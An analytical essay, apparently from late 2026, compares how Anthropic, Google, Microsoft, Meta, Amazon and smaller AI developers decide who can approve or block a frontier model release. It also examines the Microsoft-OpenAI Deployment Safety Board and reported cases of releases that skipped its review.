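Suppose Amodei wants to release Heron and the RSO thinks its safeguards are too weak. The policy does not specify what happens next. The most natural reading is that either officer can block a release, and Heron stays unreleased, because the policy calls for both to approve. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's filibuster clause, which lets the chief executive decide without waiting for the advisory group.

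But the RSO is also an employee. The policy calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" without specifying who appoints that person, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, a refusal lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it, and the RSO will know this when deciding whether to refuse. The RSO would still have considerable leverage, because replacing them during a dispute would attract attention, but they would have a veto only if nobody could get around a refusal by appointing someone else.

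The board might not hear about the disagreement either. The officers must notify the board and the trust after they approve a Risk Report, so if they cannot agree to approve one, they have no duty to notify. An RSO could still approach a director or mention the problem when Anthropic briefs the trust, but the policy doesn't require this.

Anthropic has a rule for deadlock among its seven co-founders, who control a block of shareholder votes through a jointly owned company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree how to cast those votes, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. Anthropic could adopt an equally short rule for launch disputes, stating that a model stays unreleased unless both officers approve and that any disagreement goes to the board within a week. The RSO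 would also be safer in refusing approval if only the board could dismiss them.

### Where an objection goes

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can file a noncompliance report, anonymously if they prefer. Suppose the last Risk Report described a system that monitors Heron for dangerous requests, and an engineer discovers that someone has switched the monitoring off. Anthropic has promised either to keep to the practices it describes or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, so the engineer can cite a specific rule.

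The engineer can choose who receives the report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record its findings and correct the problem if the report proves accurate. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the investigators rejected. If a report proves accurate and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

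This gives the board more information than OpenAI's framework promises, but the information may arrive late. If the engineer complains in early January and the next quarterly update is at the end of March, Anthropic could release Heron in February while the investigation continues. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a launch because of a complaint.

A complaint about the RSO's conduct must go to at least one board member. This is a useful safeguard, but the policy doesn't require that member to be an independent director, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both sit on the board. The policy also has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its separate policy on noncompliance and retaliation, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a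 violation. The informal route should help people who are worried about a launch but unsure which rule, if any, the company has broken.

Like the engineer at OpenAI, the biologist who thinks the tests missed a danger may have no broken rule to report. The biologist can better raise that objection by criticising the draft Risk Report, which works only if people can read it. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the unredacted report. They now receive a version with minimal redactions, because the company has grown and some of the evidence is highly sensitive. At least 200 employees still receive the unredacted report. A serious flaw would be hard to hide from that many readers, unless none of them would recognise it.

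Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who carry out the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The reviewers may publish their disagreements with the report as long as they leave out confidential information.

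Reviewers cannot stop a launch, and they may start too late to influence one. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. In an ordinary case, the two officers have already approved the report by then. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report, and may make this compulsory. In a marginal-risk case, the trustees can withhold approval until they have read the reviewers' comments.

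External review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If the company has concluded that it crossed the "highly capable" threshold, a heavily redacted report must be reviewed even if the trustees don't ask for it.

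About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could find that the RSO never approved a report, but they don't examine whether the RSO's approvals were right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They might notice a problem with Heron before the next report.

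### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives deploying a particular AI system as an example of a decision that might require this. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in such a case, but Anthropic did not think that permission was enough, so it created the trust to have people without a financial interest choose some of the directors.

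The trust's share of the board has grown. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. By October 2026 it elected four of seven. Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes the trust's general power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

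The trust's main influence over launches is therefore indirect. If the trustees think the company is releasing models recklessly, they can replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive. The threat is powerful, but carrying it out would be a slow way to stop Heron from launching on Thursday. Popular AI reports that, under the registration statement, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. The main exception is its role in approving a Risk Report in a marginal-risk case.

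A majority of seats also isn't always a majority of votes. LessWrong user loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October, after Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had voted on Heron's Risk Report that month and all three directors chosen by the trust had opposed it, Amodei could have broken the tie in its favor. The trust would still have had to approve the report, which is a good reason to require both approvals.

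The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appears to have chosen both. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives powers to the board as a whole but none to this committee.

One reason critics doubt the trust's independence is that shareholders may be able to abolish it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Loops examined the charter and found no such override. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. This weakens the critics' case somewhat, but any way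 of abolishing the trust would then have to be in the trust agreement, the most important document, which Anthropic had not published.

The public share sale also gave the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees are well protected from outside investors but less so from Anthropic's own people. Protection from insiders matters more in a disputed launch, because the chief executive who wants to release Heron is one of the founders.

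Trustees can also go on to work for the company they oversee. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his judgement, but trustees who know they could later join the company may be less willing to block a launch. A waiting period before a trustee could join would reduce the problem. However, the trustees elect their own successors, so Anthropic's chief executive does not choose them, unlike at OpenAI, where the chief executive chooses the SAG.

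Another concern is whether the trustees have the expertise to judge AI safety. After Cuéllar left and the astrophysicist Stubbs joined, the other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may be excellent at spotting conflicts of interest but still struggle to tell whether Heron's safety tests were any good. Their power to demand an external review is valuable partly because it gives them access to expertise they lack.

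### From a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

The current arrangement is much newer than the policy itself. Versions 1 and 2 contained a firmer promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would ordinarily have to wait if the safeguards were not ready, but both versions had exceptions. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor. Version 2 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

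The versions differed in how the company should judge this. Version 1, from September 2023, relied more on tests specified in advance and required an assessment every three months. Version 2, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months and added the affirmative case described earlier. It moved away from having the board approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. It also expanded the RSO's duties and introduced separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, with criticism from staff and advice from outside experts.

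Precise rules made lapses easy to see. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these and two other lapses had posed minimal risk, and it made version 2 more flexible. That was probably reasonable for a three-day delay, but, like OpenAI's move away from scores, it left objectors with fewer concrete grounds to cite.

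In February 2026, version 3 replaced the promise with the current system of Risk Reports. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem, because if it paused to improve its safeguards while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world might be more dangerous.

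This is a serious argument. If Anthropic delayed Heron for a year and its users switched to an equally capable model with no safeguards against biological misuse, the delay could increase the chance of an attack, yet a promise without exceptions would still require Anthropic to wait.

But version 2 already had an exception for much the same situation, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception if a careless competitor made it necessary. It is also hard to predict whether competitors would take advantage of a pause or face pressure to match it, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to expect the worst. The change also weakens the position of an objector inside the company. Under version 2, unless the exception applied, the RSO could argue that Anthropic had to stop because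 Heron's safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3, the RSO may also have to show that stopping would do more good than harm.

Even apart from its exceptions, the old promise was less absolute than it sounds, because Anthropic decided what counted as acceptable risk and could amend its standards. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic still has some duties to delay highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are containing their risks and its own safeguards are worse. It has not committed to delaying if at least one close competitor is careless about risk, although it says it would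 strongly consider a pause.

### Mythos and the November pause

Anthropic has held models back since it dropped the promise. In October 2026 Amodei said that the company had kept its Mythos model back for four months for safety reasons (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced a broader pause, on the general release of new advanced models, so that Anthropic's safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

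These decisions are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic abandoned its promise so that it would never have to stop. They also suggest that a company can be cautious without losing its investors' support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose on the news, while criticism from AI safety advocates was growing. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a pause that lasted a year.

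The chief executive publicly defended the Mythos delay and announced the November pause himself. We can't learn from either example what would happen if the RSO wanted to hold a model back and the chief executive did not. It is also unclear who can end a voluntary pause. If Amodei decides in the spring that the safeguards have caught up, the RSO should have to approve the next release, but the board and the trust will have a vote only if Anthropic's case for releasing the model depends heavily on what its competitors are doing.

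## Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and smaller developers

If a Google model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, Google releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google uses that phrase in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, but never explains who or what it refers to, even in the new glossary. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the posts that approve a launch. Most other developers with a framework give at least a general idea of who decides, but they say much less about what happens when people disagree.

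### Google's governance function

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework added a three-sentence section on governance. Google writes there that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures, but it gives neither the definitions nor the procedures. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considered it an improvement overall, but found this section thin. Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

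According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. This forum is the most likely candidate for the governance function, although Google doesn't connect the two. Even if they are the same, we don't know who sits on the forum, whether one member can hold up a launch, or whether an executive can overrule it.

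Google also has several councils that discuss safety. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs were chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director of responsibility Helen King, evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams working on them. The February report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

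A Google researcher who is worried about a launch can therefore raise the concern with senior people. But Google describes all three councils as advisory, and the one that includes Alphabet directors deals more with long-term questions than with imminent releases.

The framework requires the governance function's approval only if a model has reached a threshold. If Heron belonged to Google and its testers concluded that it was below every threshold, Google would treat the risk as acceptable without that approval. Whoever settles a dispute about the test results may therefore also decide whether the model launches. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical ones to warn that a model is approaching them. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates, and if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert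 threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but it also means Google could respond to a tester's warning by moving the threshold, and Google does not specify who has to agree to the change.

Version 3.1 extended the approval requirement to more models by adding lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". In biology and chemistry, the lower and critical thresholds differ mainly in those two words, and the GovAI researcher points out that Google doesn't explain the difference in practice. Two reviewers could agree that Heron might help someone kill fifty people and still disagree about whether fifty deaths are severe. Their disagreement would matter because Google requires a safety case only at the critical level.

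Google can update a safety case when monitoring a released model turns up new information. Any material update goes back to the governance function, which may give someone whose objection was overruled before launch another chance to raise it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also says that Google reviews safety cases before external launches, but does not name the reviewers.

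Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. The following month Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has more than ninety pages on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As with the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, we don't know whether a senior executive wanted a wider release and was overruled.

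### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from an OpenAI document of the same name, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme or their delegates. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely.

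The officers must also assess whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. An engineer who thinks the testers ran every required test on Heron but didn't try very hard can therefore argue that the recommendation fails this requirement. The same engineer would have little basis for that objection at OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft also has its evaluators record any concerns about whether a test is valid.

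If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. An officer who approved a model still rated "high" would therefore violate the framework. But the ratings depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are as open to argument as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

Microsoft describes only a recommendation in favour of deployment, which the officers can accept or reject. Taken literally, this would let the staff who write the recommendation block a launch by refusing to write it, because the officers would have nothing to approve. In practice, the officers could presumably ask someone else to write it.

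Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The older version referred to "senior decision-makers", while the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. One section allows either of them to approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Under these sections, the Chief AI Officer can block a launch that the director supports, but it is doubtful that the director can block one that the Chief AI Officer supports.

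The two also jointly assign the model's risk level before safeguards, which determines the security measures it needs. Meta has no published rule for resolving a disagreement, such as the director rating Heron "critical" and the Chief AI Officer rating it "high". The Chief AI Officer would most likely prevail, because that officer supervises the director and controls the director's staff and budget.

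Meta's new framework makes one kind of objection to a launch easier. The old version defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a manager could answer an objection by pointing to any other tool that would do the same job. The new version requires only that the model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

Meta also promises the fullest public record of the four companies. Its preparedness reports must give the reasons for the deployment decision and describe the internal process that recommended it. Meta is still developing its procedure for reporting breaches of the framework, but plans to send every report to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. An employee's complaint about the Chief AI Officer's decision would therefore go to that same officer, among others, whereas Anthropic sends complaints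 about its RSO to a board member.

Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the team that tests a model must report any crossed threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then reviews the safeguards and makes the go or no-go decision. Amazon relies on the same framework in its report to the OECD on its Nova models.

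Automatic escalation is the strength of this arrangement. A tester doesn't have to decide whether a result is worth raising with an executive, and the vice-president whose team built the model can't be the only one to hear about it. But Amazon hasn't disclosed which senior leaders decide or what voting rule they use. If the Chief Security Officer wanted to stop Heron and the vice-president wanted to launch it, each would have to persuade those leaders.

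| Developer | Who decides | Who advises | Who can block | Rule for disagreements | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The "appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | Three councils | The governance function | Escalation procedures, not described | Public safety reports and model cards |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | The staff who write the recommendation | The officers | None given | Internal recommendation and test documents; public summary of capabilities, tests and risk rating |
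| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or the director with that officer's approval | Research and product teams and other reviewers | The Chief AI Officer | None given | Public preparedness report, including reasons for the decision |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | The testing team | Senior leadership | None given | Internal safeguards report; public information on tests |

None of the four companies promises to publish objections, or even to record which of its decision-makers disagreed.

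### A board at Naver, a scientist at Cohere

Among smaller developers, Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. At Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, the chief scientist makes the final decision under delegated authority.

If Heron belonged to Naver, an executive who wanted to launch it on Friday would have to persuade the board. This is a real protection, because nobody in management can overrule the board. It also gives someone whose objection is rejected some assurance that the people who rejected it didn't build the model.

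It is hard to put the question to the directors in a form they can answer. A board might meet only every two months, and few directors can find the flaws in a biology test, so somebody below them has to decide which models and objections go on the agenda. If that person leaves out a tester's worry, the directors may approve Heron unanimously without knowing there was a dispute. As with OpenAI's SSC, a refusal by the committee may not bind the full board.

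At Cohere, a tester could take a safety concern directly to the chief scientist, who makes the launch decision. The chief scientist can understand the result, ask for another experiment that afternoon and change the decision the next day. It is also clear who is responsible if the launch goes badly.

But a chief scientist usually has a stake in the company's research and may have spent a year helping to build the model under review, which makes it hard to give a discouraging test result its full weight. Like Anthropic's RSO, a chief scientist who refused to release Heron might also lose the decision to someone more willing, because whoever delegates a power can usually take it back. Naver's management cannot get around a refusal by the full board in this way.

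Neither Naver nor Cohere gives its decision-maker much of a standard to apply. METR's survey of twelve frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found capability thresholds in nine, but not in Naver's or Cohere's. Of the two, only Naver sets conditions for halting a deployment. Cohere concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Someone who feared that Heron could help build a biological weapon would have trouble finding the relevant rule.

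I would rather have the objection heard by Naver's board and explained by Cohere's scientist.

### G42, NVIDIA, xAI and Magic

Other small developers' frameworks separate the power to stop a launch from the reasons for using it. METR recorded the combinations below in December 2025.

| Developer | Who has authority | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
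| Naver | The board or its risk committee | Yes | No |
| Cohere | The chief scientist, by delegation | No | No |
| G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi | A governance board | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA, the chipmaker | Risk teams that can intervene in launches | No | Yes |
| xAI, founded by Elon Musk | Risk owners | Yes | No |

NVIDIA's risk teams can intervene in a launch themselves, a power that few safety staff elsewhere hold on paper. But without conditions for halting deployment, they have to make the case from scratch each time. A product manager can reasonably ask why Heron should wait when the last model didn't, and the team has no agreed standard to cite. It is also unclear whether "intervene" means stopping a launch or only delaying it while someone more senior decides.

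Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, likewise has conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. Halting development also prevents a launch, but only if someone discovers the danger before training has finished.

xAI has the reverse problem. It assigns particular risks to "risk owners", which should make it clear whom to approach, but owning a risk is not the same as being able to stop a launch. METR listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Both findings can be true, because a company can promise to stop under certain conditions without giving anyone the job of checking whether they have arisen.

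Some prominent developers have published no framework. The index found none at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and recommended that the French company Mistral publish one. People at these companies may still be able to stop a launch. An Alibaba executive presumably can, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with separate safety teams for its models and for the wider group. But anyone who objects to a launch there has no public commitment to cite, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has overridden any objections.

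### How outside raters grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it used public documents and a questionnaire to the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
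|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The written comments bear more directly on launch decisions than the grades do. The institute found it unclear which body at Google can halt a deployment independently of executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. It wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the SAG, which would make the SAG's advice close to a veto. It considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways.

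The grades are a poor guide to who can stop a launch. Risk governance is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks area, and the experts chose their own weights, so readers can't work out a score for it. Google got a slightly better grade than Meta in that area even though Meta names its decision-makers and Google does not. The "governance and accountability" area is no more relevant, despite its name, because three of its four indicators cover whistleblowing and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate.

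Averaging also hides how much the seven experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that they all thought a framework mediocre, or that some admired it and others thought it worthless. The grades for Chinese companies are hard to interpret for another reason. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

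The institute also has its own views on how companies should behave. Companies can earn credit in the index for answering its questionnaire or for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A sceptic could fairly say these indicators measure agreement with the institute. But they fall outside the two areas most relevant here, and the criticism of Google matches what the GovAI researcher found independently by reading the framework.

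The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, and its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before Google restricted Argon.

### What the companies may keep to themselves

Companies can reply that a published framework only summarises much fuller internal procedures, and there is good evidence for this. Google's Launch Review forum appears in its progress report but not in its framework, and its engineers may have easy access to rules that no outsider has seen. Meta requires a risk review for launches across the company, and Amazon's framework is part of a company-wide governance programme. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, that teams have dealt with a model's risks. The 2026 edition adds that Microsoft strengthened its pre-release reviews and rebuilt its internal standard.

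An unpublished internal rule can protect the public well if people follow it, but it is easier to change than a published one, and easier to ignore because the company faces no outside embarrassment for departing from it. If Google let a single executive approve Heron after its forum had refused, an outsider comparing the launch with the framework could not tell that anything unusual had happened, since the executive might count as the appropriate governance function.

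The reply would be stronger if publishing the rule were risky or difficult. Companies have good reasons to keep test details secret, because some would help an attacker, but a rule such as "the forum decides by majority, and only the chief executive can overrule it" would not. Such rules can also be short, as OpenAI's fit on one page. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire gave companies a chance to fill gaps in their public documents, but even after Google DeepMind answered it, the institute could not determine who at Google can stop a launch.

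## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products, so a new OpenAI model can reach the public through either company. The two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review the most capable models before release. It is the only known case of two AI companies jointly approving a launch.

Suppose OpenAI finishes Heron and wants three more months to work on its safeguards, but Microsoft already has a copy and wants to put it in its search engine, Bing. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raised this worry, asking whether Microsoft's decisions would determine if an unsafe model got out, however careful OpenAI was. The post also said it was very unclear what access Microsoft had to OpenAI's models. Informal pressure may not be enough to stop a partner from launching too early. OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly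 with its Bing chatbot, which Microsoft launched in early 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in an agency story in the Lokmat Times. If both companies have to approve a release, the more cautious one can insist on waiting.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before a company built it into a product. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product, so a model in Bing should have gone through two reviews.

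| Question | Microsoft's answer in its description of the board |
|---|---|
| When did it start? | The companies established its processes in 2021 |
| Which models must it review? | Those that cross the agreed thresholds, which Microsoft does not list |
| Who sits on it? | No answer |
| How does it decide? | No answer |
| What happens if the companies disagree? | No answer |
| What record does it keep? | Documents on the model's risks, with no mention of recording objections |

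The lack of a rule for disagreements matters more here than it would inside one company, because Microsoft and OpenAI have no shared boss. If the board had three members from each company and split three to three over Heron, the result would depend on how ties are broken. If a release needed a majority, a tie would delay Heron, and each company would have something close to a veto. If the chair had a casting vote, the chair's employer would win. If each company could decide for its own products after a split, Microsoft could put Heron in Bing while OpenAI held it back, which a joint board ought to prevent.

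The board's starting date is also unclear. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. But in 2024 a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the company's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Both statements could be true if the companies agreed on a review process in 2021 and formed the board later. In that case, the group that approved GPT-4 for Bing may have had different members or rules from the board Microsoft described to the British government.

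### The test in India

The first known failure came to light through Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. The New York Times published his account that June. He said that during his time at the company, safety procedures such as the DSB rarely seemed to slow anything down.

He gave a second-hand account of events in India. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing there in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Others told him that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. The board reportedly learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

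Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had told the news site Semafor in 2023 that the tests used "earlier models". After the Times published its story, Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed Kokotajlo's claims, according to the updated article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). Shaw now said that Bing had run a small test using an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

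Kokotajlo's hearsay was therefore more accurate than Microsoft's first official statement. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, since he said that the truth emerged "after more research". But that would also be worrying, because if Microsoft needed research in 2024 to find out which model it had tested on the public in 2022, the DSB would have struggled to notice the missing approval at the time.

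Microsoft can fairly point out that the test was small, and that small tests are a good way to find problems before a wide release. It is much less clear that approving a test afterwards is a good substitute for approving it beforehand. By then the board can only reverse the release, and its members may find it awkward to conclude that a partner has been running something unsafe for weeks.

The DSB apparently relied on each company to submit its models for review. It would be better if the engineers who control the servers refused to connect a new model to outside users, even a few thousand, until they had the board's written approval. Microsoft could still have skipped the review, but someone would have had to override the check deliberately, which would have left a trace.

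### The GPT-4 features and Toner's request

The second episode, according to 2025 reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, took place in the winter of 2022, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the DSB had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the papers, which showed that the DSB had approved only one.

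Hagey was not at the meeting, so the story depends on other people's accounts. Altman may also have made an honest mistake, since a busy chief executive could easily confuse a feature submitted for review with one that had passed. Either way, the directors needed to know about the missing approvals, and they found out because one of them checked.

Asking for proof is awkward for a director because it implies that the chief executive might be wrong or dishonest. Most people won't ask every time, so a feature they don't ask about can be released without approval. OpenAI could have given its directors a list of every model and feature due for release, with the date of the DSB's decision and any conditions. Toner could then have checked the list in five minutes without asking Altman.

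The directors had other reasons to want their own source of information. Toner testified in 2026 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she had become used to the board not being told things.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

Toner was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and his lawyers used the DSB as evidence that Altman could not be trusted.

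The main dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner said in a video deposition that the model came out without a DSB review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. She knew firsthand what Altman had told the directors, but would have had to learn from others whether the DSB had reviewed the model. She also testified that she had learned that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the DSB's approval, presumably a reference to the test in India.

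Mira Murati said that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not have to go through the DSB. Hagey had earlier identified this model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed that Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

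This is stronger evidence than the Indian story was at first, because Murati took part in both conversations and was under oath. But she did not hear what the lawyers told Altman, and he might have misunderstood Kwon or spoken to someone else in the department. Her discovery also doesn't establish what happened to the model next. If she sent it to the DSB after speaking to Kwon, Toner was wrong about the missing review, or the review came too late for the launch.

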